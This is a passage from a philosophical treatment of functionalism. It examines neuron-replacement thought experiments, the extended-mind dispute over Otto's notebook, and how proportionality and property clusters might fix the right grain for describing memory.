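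Some molecular evidence suggests that the brains of different species can look more alike when we examine them more closely. John Bickle argues that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice use the same chain of molecular reactions to turn fragile new memories into lasting ones. By altering one protein in the chain, researchers have produced animals with normal short-term memory that cannot form long-term memories. Fly and mouse brains have very different anatomy, so the similarity appears only at a finer grain. Aizawa replies that the proteins themselves, and the DNA that codes for them, vary between species. Weiskopf (2011), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, uses early vision to argue that different physical mechanisms in different species can converge on the same functional properties at several levels, and that we can see this without artificially coarse categories.

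### Replacing neurons with chips

Bickle's flies and mice are made of the same sort of material. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers considers a case where the material changes but the brain's organisation stays the same. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips until no neurons remain. Each chip responds to its neighbours as the old neuron did, so the person goes on talking and acting as before.

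Chalmers uses the case to argue that any system with the same organisation as a conscious person, at a fine enough grain, has the same experiences. The grain is fine enough if the organisation at that level determines how the system behaves and how it would behave in other circumstances.

Suppose that the person has no experiences once all the neurons are gone. If the experiences stopped suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended them. If they faded, the person would at some stage see only a faint pink but sincerely report a bright red, while reasoning well about everything else. Chalmers finds both possibilities very implausible and concludes that the experiences would remain. This is not a proof, since someone could accept that people might be badly wrong about their own experiences in such unusual circumstances.

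Much less is at stake in asking whether the person still has short-term memory. If the chips preserve the organisation, the person still rehearses names, loses some when the list is too long, and uses the rest in reasoning. Few people would deny that this is short-term memory, though it is doubtful whether such chips could exist.

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Rosa Cao argues that very different materials may not be able to have the brain's organisation. She doesn't dispute Chalmers's principle that the same organisation brings the same experience.

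### What neurons do besides firing

A neuron receives electrical pulses and sends out a pulse when it has received enough, but it also does many other things that affect what the brain does next. A chip could receive and send pulses in this way, so the replacement story would be easiest to believe if neurons did nothing else.

Neurons change in response to their own activity, so a chip that replaces a neuron must alter its future responses as the neuron would have. Parts of a neuron's branches can also produce local signals that release chemicals nearby but rarely affect the rest of the cell. A chip with one input stage and one output wire would leave out these local signals, even if it fired at exactly the right times.

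Some signals, such as nitric oxide, do not travel along connections between neurons. Nitric oxide is a gas that spreads through tissue and affects nearby cells, so a chip that sends pulses only to the neuron's usual partners would not reproduce the gas's effects. Brains also contain glial cells, which keep neurons alive and help regulate the connections between them. In fruit flies, glial cells called astrocytes directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. So even if we replaced every neuron in a fly perfectly, the fly would behave differently if we removed its glial cells.

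Cao is particularly interested in substances with several functions. Cells use a molecule called ATP to carry energy, but neurons and glial cells also use it as a signal, and they respond to adenosine, which forms when ATP breaks down. A similar molecule based on guanosine cannot simply replace ATP, because neurons have receptors for guanosine too, and these produce partly different effects. Since the brain's energy supply is also involved in its signalling, a battery-powered chip replacing a neuron would have to reproduce the signals that came from the neuron's use of energy.

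Each extra job narrows the choice of material. Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a million candidate materials and each job independently rules out nine in ten. After six jobs, only one remains. Real jobs are not independent, and a designer could divide them among several devices, for instance by pairing a chip with a small pump that releases nitric oxide. But the pump would then have to respond to everything that affects the neuron's own release of the gas, so dividing the jobs creates new connections to reproduce.

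Speed matters as well. Someone who reacts in a fifth of a second can sometimes catch a glass as it falls from a table. A copy of their brain that ran a thousand times more slowly would take over three minutes to react. Cao notes that simulating less than a millisecond of an interaction between two proteins takes an enormous amount of computing. A substitute that had to simulate the brain's chemistry molecule by molecule could well be too slow to do what the brain does. Calculating only the effects of the chemistry might be faster, if someone could find a short enough way to do it.

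Peter Godfrey-Smith has raised related doubts. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), he emphasises that living cells work at a tiny scale, where heat constantly jostles molecules in water and individual events are partly random. A machine with large, stable parts might resemble a cell coarsely but would work differently in detail. He also points to the rhythms of activity that spread across whole brains, and to the electric fields around active neurons, which can influence other neurons without a synapse between them. A computer could calculate these rhythms and fields without its own circuits having them.

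These facts are a bigger problem for the gradual replacement than for the finished system. Halfway through, the chips have to exchange nitric oxide, ATP and much else with living cells. Once chips have replaced every cell, they could send each other numbers for the concentrations of these substances, as long as each number has the effects the substance had. Under Chalmers's definition, the finished system could then have the same organisation as the brain. But his argument about fading experience needs the halfway stages, so it is weaker if nobody could build them.

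### Hard, impossible or irrelevant

Three claims are easily confused here. The first is that the brain's detailed organisation would be hard to realise in another material, and the second is that this would be impossible. The third is that the detail is part of a particular faculty's role, so a system without that detail would lack the faculty.

Cao's examples make a strong case that a detailed role would be hard to realise outside brains. She also quotes Marr, who made a similar observation about algorithms. A brain has about ten thousand connections per cell, whereas a conventional computer has roughly one per logic gate, so an algorithm that suits one may be very inefficient on the other.

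There is less evidence that it is impossible to realise a detailed role in anything but a brain. To establish that, one would have to show that the laws of nature rule out every other material and combination of materials, including those nobody has invented. Cao thinks the brain's many overlapping functions make alternatives much less likely than Putnam supposed. That is a reasonable guess, but her examples come from the only kind of system we know that performs all these functions, and an engineer would not have to build from cells, as evolution did.

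Even if only neurons could do everything that brains do, it would not follow that being made of neurons is part of any mental role. In Cao's example, the brain's greyish pink colour has no function, yet probably no collection of materials looks green and can also do everything a brain does. If so, a working green copy is impossible, even though colour has nothing to do with thinking. Similarly, neurons might be the only things that could realise a role whose description never mentions them.

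We have to decide separately for each faculty whether the detail belongs to its role. If the role of vision included the exact pattern of spines on the neurons in a person's visual cortex, people would have a different faculty every few months, because the pattern changes. This counts against including the arrangement of the parts, but not against including the chemistry, which stays much the same. Adenosine is a better test of whether to include the chemistry. It makes people sleepy, and caffeine keeps them awake by blocking its receptors. Caffeine might have no effect on the concentration of a machine without adenosine. It would be odd to deny on those grounds that the machine had attention, though a theory of how attention fails in tired people might well include caffeine's effect.

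Cao limits her doubts to the whole collection of states and processes that make up an ordinary mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about other realisers of very specific abilities tested under narrow conditions, because far fewer properties matter for those. She cites artificial neural networks that reproduce some of the responses found in animals' visual systems. Short-term memory for lists of names is narrower than a whole mental life but broader than most laboratory tasks, especially if its role includes supplying material for reasoning. So Cao's argument gives us little reason to say that this kind of memory can exist only in brains, and it doesn't show that an existing machine has it.

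Experience might depend on biology even if memory does not. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block considers whether experience depends on the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations, as well as on the computations themselves. If it does, a chip could play the whole functional role and still lack experience. Cao's view, by contrast, is still functionalist, since she thinks biology may matter because of what it does.

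The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a view closer to Cao's in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on many machines, but a brain has no such clean division between what it does and what it is made of. Seth takes this as a reason to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, and suggests that being alive may be necessary. The lack of a clean division supports the claim that a brain would be hard to copy, but it supports the claim about consciousness only if experience depends on the processes that are hard to copy.

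Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, treat a requirement for a particular material as a limit on what can realise the organisation at a given level, rather than giving such views a separate place in their five-level hierarchy. Someone can therefore agree with a functionalist about the role and still disagree about which materials could play it. An engineer could make progress on that disagreement about memory by building a candidate and testing it, but a machine that behaved exactly like a person would not settle Block's question about experience.

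## The dispute over whether a notebook can be memory

Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he learns something useful, he writes it down. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, finds in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Inga hears about the same exhibition, thinks for a moment, recalls the address and sets off.

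*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers 1998) uses two imagined people, Otto and Inga, to argue that a mind can include things outside the body. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was already in her memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. If they are right, the notebook is part of Otto's memory.

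Whether they are right depends on grain. Otto's notebook qualifies as memory if memory is whatever stores information and later makes it available to guide action, but not if the role also includes the particular ways in which people learn and forget. The dispute is probably the most fully argued case of choosing a grain for a single faculty, because the critics used laboratory research on memory and their opponents had to explain why those findings should not count.

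### Parity, and the phone directory

Clark and Chalmers rely on what philosophers now call the parity principle. It holds that if something outside the head does a job we would call cognitive without hesitation if it happened inside the head, then that job is cognitive. They illustrate this with a game like Tetris, in which a player must judge whether a shape will fit into a gap. The player might rotate the shape in imagination, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or use a future brain implant that rotates it just as the computer does. They ask why the computer's work should not count as cognitive if the implant's does.

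As Weiskopf (2008) points out in *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries*, functionalists have always accepted that something outside the body could play the role of a belief. They still need to determine whether Otto's notebook does. Clark and Chalmers give four reasons for thinking so. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he trusts that information automatically, and he consciously accepted it in the past. They are unsure whether to require the last condition, because people pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing.

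The philosopher Robert Rupert thinks the last condition, that Otto has consciously endorsed the information, is necessary. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he observes that anyone with a phone can easily call directory enquiries, does so when they need a number, and trusts the answer. Without the last condition, Otto would therefore have a true belief about the phone number of everyone in the directory. The condition rules this out, but it also gives a special role to Otto's consciousness, which is presumably in his head. If the notebook's contents become beliefs only once Otto's brain has approved them, it seems more natural to say that he is using a tool.

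Rupert accepts that people depend on their surroundings in ways that psychologists used to overlook, but denies that this makes the surroundings part of the mind. For example, most people need pen and paper to multiply large numbers. On Rupert's view, the paper helps them think, but the thinking happens in the person.

Clark and Chalmers could reply that they are proposing a better use of the word "belief", whatever people ordinarily say. They think a broader notion that covers Otto would be more useful in explanation. Rupert therefore turns to psychology to test that claim.

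### What a notebook would do in a memory experiment

Experimenters often test memory with pairs of words. In one version, volunteers learn a list of married couples until they can give the wife's name when they hear the husband's. The experimenter then says that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and asks the volunteers to learn the new pairs. They learn the second list significantly more slowly than the first, and more slowly than a list of entirely new names, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. For example, having learned that John is married to Sally makes it harder to learn that he is now married to Mary.

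Rupert asks us to imagine someone who does the experiment with a notepad. She writes down the first list, answers questions from it and puts it aside. Then she writes down the second list. When the experimenter says "John", she looks at the new page and says "Mary". The first list doesn't slow her down, and she doesn't improve with practice because she gets every answer right on the first attempt.

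The generation effect is an improvement in memory for material that people have worked on themselves. In 1969 Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower gave two groups pairs of words. One group received a sentence linking each pair, such as "The cow chased the ball", and the other made up their own sentences. Those who made up their own were significantly better at supplying the second word of a pair when shown the first.

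With a notebook, it should make no difference who made up the sentences. If the experimenter writes all of them into people's notebooks and lets them look during the test, everyone can read off "ball". Rupert considers whether the effect might return if people did the writing themselves, since they might then find the right page more easily. But they could prevent that by putting all the pairs on one page, whereas someone who relies on internal memory cannot choose to remember other people's sentences as well as her own.

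Forgetting is different too. Rupert cites the psychologist John Anderson, who found that much of the data on forgetting follows a power law, in which each doubling of the delay multiplies the amount recalled by the same fraction. If that fraction is four-fifths, for example, someone who recalls 80% of a list after one day will recall 64% after two days, about 51% after four and about 41% after eight. Someone using a legible notebook would score 100% every time until he lost it, and 0% after that.

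Rupert predicted these results for notebooks without testing them, but they are hard to doubt. Otto's notebook could produce something like negative transfer if it had two pages headed "Couples" and he sometimes opened the wrong one. Rupert argues that notebook users can avoid such effects, while people who rely on their own memories cannot.

Rupert's other evidence comes from conversation. Mark Rowlands, another defender of extended minds, had argued that working memory, which people use while carrying out a task, consists mainly of external records. His reason was that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, too few for complicated tasks. Rupert replies that people in a long conversation keep track of who said what and how it bears on the present point without writing anything down. Someone who tried to do this on paper would spend the conversation scribbling and turning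 pages. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch have suggested that a few cues in short-term memory point to a much larger structure in long-term memory, keeping it within easy reach. Chess grandmasters, for example, can keep track of as many as thirty games at once while blindfolded.

This is good evidence against Rowlands's claim about working memory, but weaker evidence against Clark and Chalmers. Otto's notebook is supposed to replace his long-term memory for facts such as addresses, and nothing in the story requires him to use it to follow a conversation. The experiments with pairs of words are more relevant to Clark and Chalmers, because they concern information that a person stores and later retrieves.

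### Would "generic memory" explain anything?

A defender of extended minds can accept all these differences and say there are several kinds of memory, as psychologists already believe. Human memory and notebooks would then both belong to a broader kind, which Rupert calls generic memory. Someone has a generic memory of a fact if they have some sort of access to it.

Rupert doubts that this generic kind of memory would be of any use. He imagines a man who lives in a library and so, in the generic sense, remembers everything in its books. Knowing that the man has access to the answer to a hard question hardly helps explain why he can answer it, since most people can find such an answer with enough time and motivation. We need to know how he finds it, and walking to the right shelf is very different from closing one's eyes and remembering. Similarly, if Otto keeps a list of couples in his notebook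 and a woman called Sarah memorises it, they will perform differently when an experimenter changes the pairs. The explanation has to mention how each of them gets at the information, which the generic description leaves out.

Rupert also doesn't think that the variety of human memory systems helps Clark and Chalmers. Those systems seem to share many features that notebooks lack, including the regular patterns of learning and forgetting. Psychologists who think the human systems have little in common tend to conclude that there is no general kind called memory, which wouldn't help Clark and Chalmers either.

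Rupert's argument makes it hard for a functionalist to defend Otto's notebook as memory. If scientific psychology specifies the role of memory, the role will include negative transfer, the generation effect and the pattern of forgetting, and the notebook won't fit. If common sense specifies the role, Rupert thinks the notebook still won't fit, because nobody would say "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach", whereas Otto does see what is in his notebook. This second objection is weaker. Clark and Chalmers had already mentioned the Terminator, the film robot that retrieves information by displaying it in its own field of vision, and viewers have no trouble understanding that the robot is remembering something.

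### Rowlands's deadlock

Michael Wheeler's *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (2010) accepts that notebooks and human memories differ in the ways Rupert describes, but denies that the differences matter. Wheeler sees no reason why the fine details of human memory should set the standard. He compares parity to equality before the law. If two citizens have a right to equal treatment, the courts must judge both by a standard that is independent of either, rather than treat one however they happened to treat the other. Likewise, he thinks we should first say what makes something cognitive without mentioning where it is, and only then look at brains and notebooks.

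Rupert takes his standard from a psychology that has mostly studied what goes on inside human beings. Wheeler therefore accuses him of assuming a chauvinist form of functionalism, which assumes what he needed to prove.

Rowlands noticed that this accusation applies equally to Wheeler, who seems no more entitled to assume a coarse grain without argument than Rupert is to assume a fine one. Settling the dispute about Otto would therefore require settling the one between liberal and chauvinist functionalists, which is almost as old as functionalism itself. Rowlands has no reason to exaggerate this problem, since he also defends the view that Otto's memory extends beyond his brain.

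Wheeler tries to resolve the dispute by imagining another person. Her memory is entirely inside her head, and she stores and retrieves information selectively, as the situation requires, but she doesn't show the generation effect. Wheeler argues that psychologists would be fascinated by her and would study her as an unusual case of memory, not conclude that she had none. So the generation effect cannot be essential to memory, and its absence is no reason to deny that Otto's notebook is part of his. The psychologists would also be using the broad notion of memory to guide their research, which answers Rupert's charge that the notion is of no use.

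The first part of this argument is convincing, because denying that this woman has a memory would be as absurd as denying that signers have one. But she lacks only one of the features on Rupert's list. As far as we know, she still confuses old pairs with new ones, forgets at the usual rate and gets better with practice. Her case therefore doesn't show that something could lack all these features and still be memory.

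The second part shows less than Wheeler needs. A broad notion can help researchers decide what to study without explaining what they find. The category "vehicle" is useful in a traffic survey, but it doesn't explain why a van broke down. Psychologists would also find the woman interesting because they would expect her to show the generation effect, like other people. Nobody expects a notebook to show it, so its absence there isn't puzzling. This suggests that psychologists would be comparing her with a narrower kind that excludes notebooks.

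It is also unclear whether the notebook meets Wheeler's own standard. He says that a mechanism must store and retrieve information in a way that suits the context to count as memory at all. Otto decides what to write down and when to look it up, while the notebook only stores what he writes. Wheeler can reply that the memory system is Otto together with his notebook, and that this combination is selective. Rupert would agree, but say that Otto is selective in how he uses the notebook. Their disagreement is then about whether a tool is part of the activity it is used for, and choosing a grain will not settle that.

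Wheeler does not think the coarser grain is always right. He suggests that any cognitive system may have to respond to partial damage by getting slightly worse at many things instead of losing a few completely. Artificial neural networks tend to do this because of how their many simple units work together, which is a fine-grained fact about them. But if someone tears the page about museums out of Otto's notebook, Otto loses everything on that page and nothing else. Wheeler points out that Otto might carry a neural network on a portable device, in which case its fine-grained organisation would be outside his body. A defender of extended minds can therefore accept a fine grain, since it does not automatically keep the mind inside the head.

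### Sprevak's Martian with ink in its head

Mark Sprevak, in *Extended Cognition and Functionalism* (2009), argued that functionalists cannot stop at Otto. He starts from two principles. One is that a Martian could have a mind even if its psychology differed from ours in detail, as Block's Martians did. The other is the parity principle. Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, sets out how he combines them:

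1. We can imagine a Martian whose memory consists of ink marks inside its head. It makes new marks to store new information, and we would still say that it remembers things.
2. The role of memory must therefore be coarse enough to include a store of ink marks.
3. By the parity principle, it makes no difference whether such a store is inside or outside the head.
4. So Otto's notebook is part of his memory.

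Clark and Chalmers would welcome this conclusion, but the same reasoning supports much more extreme ones. A Martian's memory might work like a library, an address book or the internet. If so, a library is part of the memory of anyone who uses it. Sprevak's most extreme example is a program on his computer that can calculate dates in the Mayan calendar 5,000 years ahead. He has never run it and doesn't know it is there. But a Martian might have been born with the same program in its head and never used it, and we might well count that program as one of the Martian's mental abilities. By the same reasoning, Sprevak already has the ability to calculate Mayan dates. He considers this absurd and concludes that functionalism, which implies it, is false.

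The obvious defence is that Otto constantly uses his notebook and trusts it, whereas Sprevak has never opened the program. But for each of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, Sprevak can describe a Martian that fails it. A Martian that quickly checked everything it recalled before trusting it would still have memories. Drayson replies that Clark and Chalmers offered these conditions as features of stored beliefs, not of everything cognitive, so it doesn't matter that imagination, for instance, fails to meet them. She admits that someone would still have to work out suitable conditions for every other kind of mental state.

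Wheeler objects to the Mayan example. If the program is not part of anyone's mind when it is on a desk, it should not become part of a mind just because it is in a Martian's head. Thinking otherwise favours the inside of the head, which violates the parity principle. We may count the Martian's program as part of its mind because we imagine it as closely connected to the Martian's perception and reasoning. Drayson adds that the more closely connected it is, the less it resembles the program on the desk, and parity applies only to things that do the same job.

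This deals with the unused program but not with the ink marks, which the Martian uses all the time, as Otto uses his notebook. It also relies on an account of what makes something cognitive, wherever that thing is located. Wheeler hopes to get one from science, while Clark prefers to rely on everyday judgements, partly because he suspects that the mechanisms of thought are too varied for a single scientific theory. Until we have such an account, we can't tell how many libraries would count as cognitive under it.

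### Having a mind without having beliefs

Nicholas Shea (2018) rejects the second of Sprevak's steps. In *Functionalist Interrelations Amongst Human Psychological States Inter Se, ditto for Martians*, he distinguishes what makes something a psychological state at all from what makes it a particular kind of state, such as a belief. Functionalists have good reason to say that Martians can have psychological states, but no comparable reason to say that those states must be beliefs and desires, because what makes a state a belief is partly its relations to a person's desires, perceptions and intentions. Martians might have different states, related in different ways.

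Suppose psychologists find that human beliefs are directly available to consciousness and that people form them by deliberate judgement. Shea would let psychologists include these facts in the role of belief, but Sprevak would not, because some Martian's states might be different. On Shea's view, the Martian's ink marks could still be psychological states because of how they relate to the rest of the Martian's mind. The entries in Otto's notebook may not be related to his other states in the right way to be beliefs, and they have no relation to any Martian's states. Shea concludes that functionalists can accept Martian minds while holding that few if any human beliefs are outside the head.

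A drawback of Shea's view is that Martians may turn out to have no beliefs. Block thought this crude chauvinism when Psychofunctionalists said it, but they seemed to deny Martians any mental life, whereas Shea grants them a rich one that needs its own vocabulary. Many people will still find it odd that a Martian who walks to 53rd Street to see an exhibition doesn't believe that the museum is there.

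This is easier to accept for memory. A Martian that keeps five hundred names available without rehearsal seems to have no short-term memory, and saying so is not insulting. Shea's distinction also leaves open how coarsely psychological states in general should be described. If the description were coarse enough, Otto's notebook might contain psychological states of an unfamiliar kind, though not beliefs.

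### The drumstick and the pen

Jack Wadham thinks that Clark and Sprevak make the same mistake. When a critic points out a difference between Otto and Inga, Clark usually responds by imagining a creature that differs from us in the same way. One critic notes that people remember the last few items on a list best, but Otto's notebook doesn't show this effect. Clark imagines a Martian that is just like us except that it doesn't show the effect either. He argues that we would surely say the Martian has a memory, so the difference is unimportant. Another critic notes that Otto can put his notebook down, so Clark imagines a creature with detachable parts in its brain. Sprevak uses the same method to reject Clark's conditions one by one.

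Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, imagines someone using this kind of argument to prove that a drumstick is a pen. If you object that the drumstick doesn't write, they reply that a pen that has run out of ink doesn't either. If you add that it doesn't look like a pen, they reply that a pen could look like anything. Both replies are correct, but they don't make the drumstick a pen.

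The mistake is one of logic. From

*for each feature, something could lack that feature and still be a pen*

it does not follow that

*something could lack all the features and still be a pen*.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, whose functionalism Clark adopts, list six typical features of pens: they use ink, fit in the hand, are for writing, are called "pens", are barrel-shaped and have nibs. They say that a pen needs enough of these features, and that "enough" may be vague. If, say, four are enough, a pen can lack any two. A drumstick has at most two of the six, so it isn't a pen, although no single missing feature rules it out.

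This applies to Wheeler's imaginary woman as well as to Clark's Martians. She lacks one typical feature of human memory, while Otto's notebook lacks several. Besides those on Rupert's list, Wadham mentions that people normally can't choose what to believe, and that blinding Otto would cut him off from his "beliefs" about addresses.

Clark might answer that his critics were the ones who treated single features as essential, and that he only showed they were wrong. He could then require something to meet enough of his own conditions, which would exclude the Mayan program. Wadham replies that critics such as Rupert could use the same approach, combining the differences they cite to exclude the notebook.

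Wadham claims that neither Clark nor Sprevak has shown what common-sense functionalism implies about Otto's notebook. He doesn't claim to have proved that the notebook is not part of Otto's memory. To settle the question, we would need to know which features count and how many are enough, and common sense gives no clear answer for intermediate cases. Counting features could also mislead us, because they may not be independent. Negative transfer and the generation effect could both result from the way brains link one item to another. If so, the notebook differs from human memory in one large way that shows up in two experiments. Whether to count that as one difference or two depends on why we are comparing the notebook with human memory.

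### An implant in place of the notebook

Suppose surgeons give Otto an implant that stores the same sentences as his notebook and brings them to mind when he wonders about something. Location is no longer an issue, and it would be strange to say he is consulting a tool. Even the objection about the phone directory is less persuasive, since someone with the directory in his implant might reasonably say he knew all the numbers.

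Rupert's experiments would come out the same for the implant as for the notebook. Otto would learn the second list of couples as easily as the first, and he would remember the sentence about the cow equally well whoever had made it up. So these experiments bear on whether any mechanism, inside or outside the head, plays the role of human memory. Rupert's distinction between optional and unavoidable effects also applies to mechanisms inside the head. An engineer could program the implant to mix up old and new couples now and then, which would make Otto's scores look more normal. But those scores would be poor evidence that the implant stored information as a brain does, because the engineer could remove the confusion without changing anything else.

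The objections to Rupert also apply to the implant. Wheeler is right that nobody may reject it just because it lacks the generation effect. But after Wadham, its supporters can't dismiss its differences from ordinary memory one at a time, and have to defend it despite all of them together. Sprevak's argument also requires people to apply their criterion for memory consistently, even if they reject his conclusion about functionalism. If the implant is memory because it stores information and returns it on request, then so is a cloakroom that stores letters. The implant must also meet any condition they add to exclude the cloakroom.

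Psychologists might decide that the implant is too unlike human memory to share the name, perhaps because it never forgets. Given Shea's distinction, that would not show that the implant is outside Otto's mind. They might need a new word for what it does.

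## Choosing the grain by what is to be explained

Whether Otto's implant counts as memory may depend on why someone is comparing it with ordinary memory. Some philosophers build on this idea by proposing that the right grain for describing a faculty is the one at which generalisations about it hold. For memory, these include that people recall fewer words when the words are long, and that they lose old items as new ones arrive. A coarser description would include the cloakroom, which doesn't lose old coats as new ones arrive, while a finer one would exclude signers, even though the same generalisations hold for them. This approach only needs generalisations about the faculty being described, whereas Block's universal psychology would have needed generalisations about every possible mind.

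### A pigeon that pecks at red

Stephen Yablo calls a cause proportional to its effect when it is specific enough to bring the effect about and no more specific than that. He illustrated the idea in 1992 with Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. Suppose she pecks at a scarlet target. The proportional cause is that the target is red. As The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) explains, "scarlet" seems too specific, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. "Coloured" would be too general, since she ignores green.

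The exact version, which comes from Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, uses the idea of screening off:

*x screens off y from an effect if, had x occurred without y, the effect would still have occurred.*

Yablo treats being red as a part of being scarlet, because being scarlet includes being red and adds something to it. A cause must then meet two conditions:

1. None of its parts screens it off from the effect.
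2. It screens off anything that has it as a part.

The target's being scarlet fails the first condition because Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet. Its being red therefore screens off its being scarlet. Its being red meets both conditions, because she would not have pecked if the target had been coloured but not red, and because redness screens off every shade of red, including scarlet. For a pigeon trained to peck only at scarlet, the same test would pick out the target's being scarlet as the cause, so proportionality does not always favour the coarser description.

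Yablo defends mental causation against the objection that if a brain state is enough to make someone wince, her pain can seem to contribute nothing. He replies that she would still have winced if a different brain state had realised the pain, so the pain is better proportioned to the wince than the brain state is. He also describes a contestant who wins a game show because her beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. Explaining her win by her correct belief that salty snacks make people thirsty would be too specific, since she would also have won if the questions had been different. Faculties resemble the contestant's general accuracy. The short-term memory that let someone repeat "Chad" would also have let them repeat "Malta".

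Yablo denies that the scarlet colour caused the pecking. On a weaker view, "scarlet" may also be true, but "red" is the better answer. The difference matters less for the grain of a role than one might expect. It can be true that a hearing man remembered "Chad" by rehearsing speech sounds, but it is a mistake to make that detail a requirement for short-term memory and conclude that signers have none.

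### Coarsening until prediction gets worse

We can turn proportionality into a rule for describing roles. We start with a detailed description and treat more and more states as the same, stopping when this would make predictions about interventions worse. An intervention is a change that someone makes to a system, such as repainting a target. The rule uses interventions because a description that predicts well when nobody interferes may fail when someone does. If the red targets in Sophie's cage happened to be the round ones, "round" would predict her pecking as well as "red" did, but it would wrongly predict that she would peck a round target that someone had painted green.

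Suppose an experimenter has eight cards, four in different shades of red and four in other colours. She can group them into two categories, red and not red, without making her predictions any worse. If she merged those two categories, she would have to make the same prediction for every card and would be wrong about four of them. The lists in the lookup version of the drinks machine merged into two states in much the same way.

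How much detail we need in a description of short-term memory depends on what we want to predict. If we want to know what happens when a list grows from four words to twelve, we can ignore whether people rehearse in speech or in sign, because both groups will lose items. But the difference matters if we want to know what happens when people have to keep their hands moving. Moving their hands interfered with rehearsal for Wilson and Emmorey's signers, and there is little reason to expect the same of someone who rehearses in speech. We therefore need a list of effects and interventions before we can apply the rule.

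It also needs a tolerance. Suppose three people can recall six, seven and eight digits, and we group people whose scores differ by no more than one. We could group the first person with the second, or the second with the third, but not all three, because six and eight differ by two. The scores give us no reason to prefer either pair. If we allowed a difference of two, all three would be in one group. A functionalist who says that two people share a mental state if they approximately fit the same theory must also choose a tolerance, and it is hard to see how to choose one without knowing what the theory is for.

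### Clusters with a common cause

One prediction is a weak basis for a faculty, since we expect to learn many things about someone when we learn that they have a working short-term memory. The philosopher Richard Boyd explained why some categories are so informative through his account of natural kinds, which are categories that reflect how the world is organised and not just how people choose to sort it. On his account, many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, and no single property is essential.

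De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* argues, for example, that the process underlying a disease explains why its symptoms, response to treatment and likely course tend to go together. A patient can have flu without a fever, because the same process may be producing the other symptoms.

Short-term memory would then be whatever mechanism explains why a small capacity, trouble with long words and confusion between similar words tend to go together. This improves on counting features, because two features with the same cause no longer count twice. It also explains why Wheeler's imaginary woman, who lacks the generation effect, still has a memory, provided the usual mechanism produces everything else. An implant programmed to mix up married couples would have one of the usual properties without the usual mechanism.

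Boyd's account was meant to keep human choices out of the matter. In 2009 Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argued that they come back in when we decide which mechanisms define kinds. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, divide his argument into three problems:

- **Boundaries.** Many things influence how a mechanism behaves, and someone has to decide which of them are parts of it.
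- **Abstraction.** One can describe a rat's memory for a maze as a map in the hippocampus, a network of cells or a set of changes at synapses. Two mechanisms may match under one description and differ under another.
- **Mismatches between causes and clusters.** In late-stage syphilis, one infection can lead to different disease processes with different symptoms. Someone trying to prevent the disease would group these patients together, while someone treating them might not.

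Craver says that convention enters "partly but ineliminably". It enters only partly because our interests determine which of the many real causes we use for sorting, not whether an infection causes a symptom.

Onishi and Serpico examine two attempts to avoid the problem. Muhammad Ali Khalidi replaces mechanisms with looser networks of causes, but Onishi and Serpico argue that someone still has to choose which causes to include. Matthew Slater requires only that a cluster of properties be stable, regardless of what keeps it stable. They think this leaves out the underlying process, which scientists sometimes need to consider to judge whether a pattern will hold in new cases.

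### One memory or several

Research on memory shows how these choices work in practice. Surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M., in an effort to control life-threatening epilepsy. He could still read, write, remember much of his childhood and learn new skills, but he could no longer retain new facts or events. Psychologists call memory for facts and events declarative, and memory for skills procedural. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, sets out the usual argument for treating them as two kinds of memory:

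1. Something can disrupt declarative memory without disrupting procedural memory, and vice versa.
2. If two abilities can be disrupted independently, they have different realisers.
3. So declarative and procedural memory have different realisers.
4. Any one instance of a natural kind has only one realiser. If we find two, we have found two kinds.
5. So declarative and procedural memory are different kinds.

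This differs from ordinary multiple realisation, because the two realisers are in the same person. Craver accepts the conclusion but not the general principle in step 4. A surgeon can remove one kidney and leave the other working, yet nobody thinks that the two kidneys do different kinds of filtering. Craver therefore adds that we should split a faculty only if the supposed parts also differ in what sets them off, what they contribute or how they arose. The two kinds of memory do differ in these ways. People acquire skills by practising them, and facts by encountering them. Even sea slugs have procedural memory, which probably evolved first. (Step 2 is open to question too. Craver cites work by David Plaut suggesting that damage can separate abilities that share a single network.)

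The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran used a similar argument to conclude that the self is an illusion. One of his examples was a woman who, after carbon monoxide poisoning, could not recognise the shapes of objects by sight but could post a letter through a slot without error. He inferred that separate systems handle conscious sight and visually guided movement, so no single self is in charge of both. Craver replies that a mouse also contains many independent mechanisms, and we don't conclude that there are no mice. A self, like a mouse, is a thing that does many things. Remembering, by contrast, is an activity. A mechanism is always a mechanism of some activity, and it includes only the parts that help to explain that activity.

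This is a sensible way to save both memory research and the self, but it requires us to describe an activity before we can count its mechanisms. If we describe the activity as "retaining facts", H.M.'s hippocampus was part of the mechanism. If we describe it as "making a fragile memory last", we might group very different memories together. Bickle claimed that sea slugs and mice do this through the same chain of molecular reactions. If he is right, someone designing a drug to strengthen memories might group a slug's learned reflex with a mouse's memory of a maze. But H.M.'s doctor would be unwise to group his memory for facts with his memory for skills.

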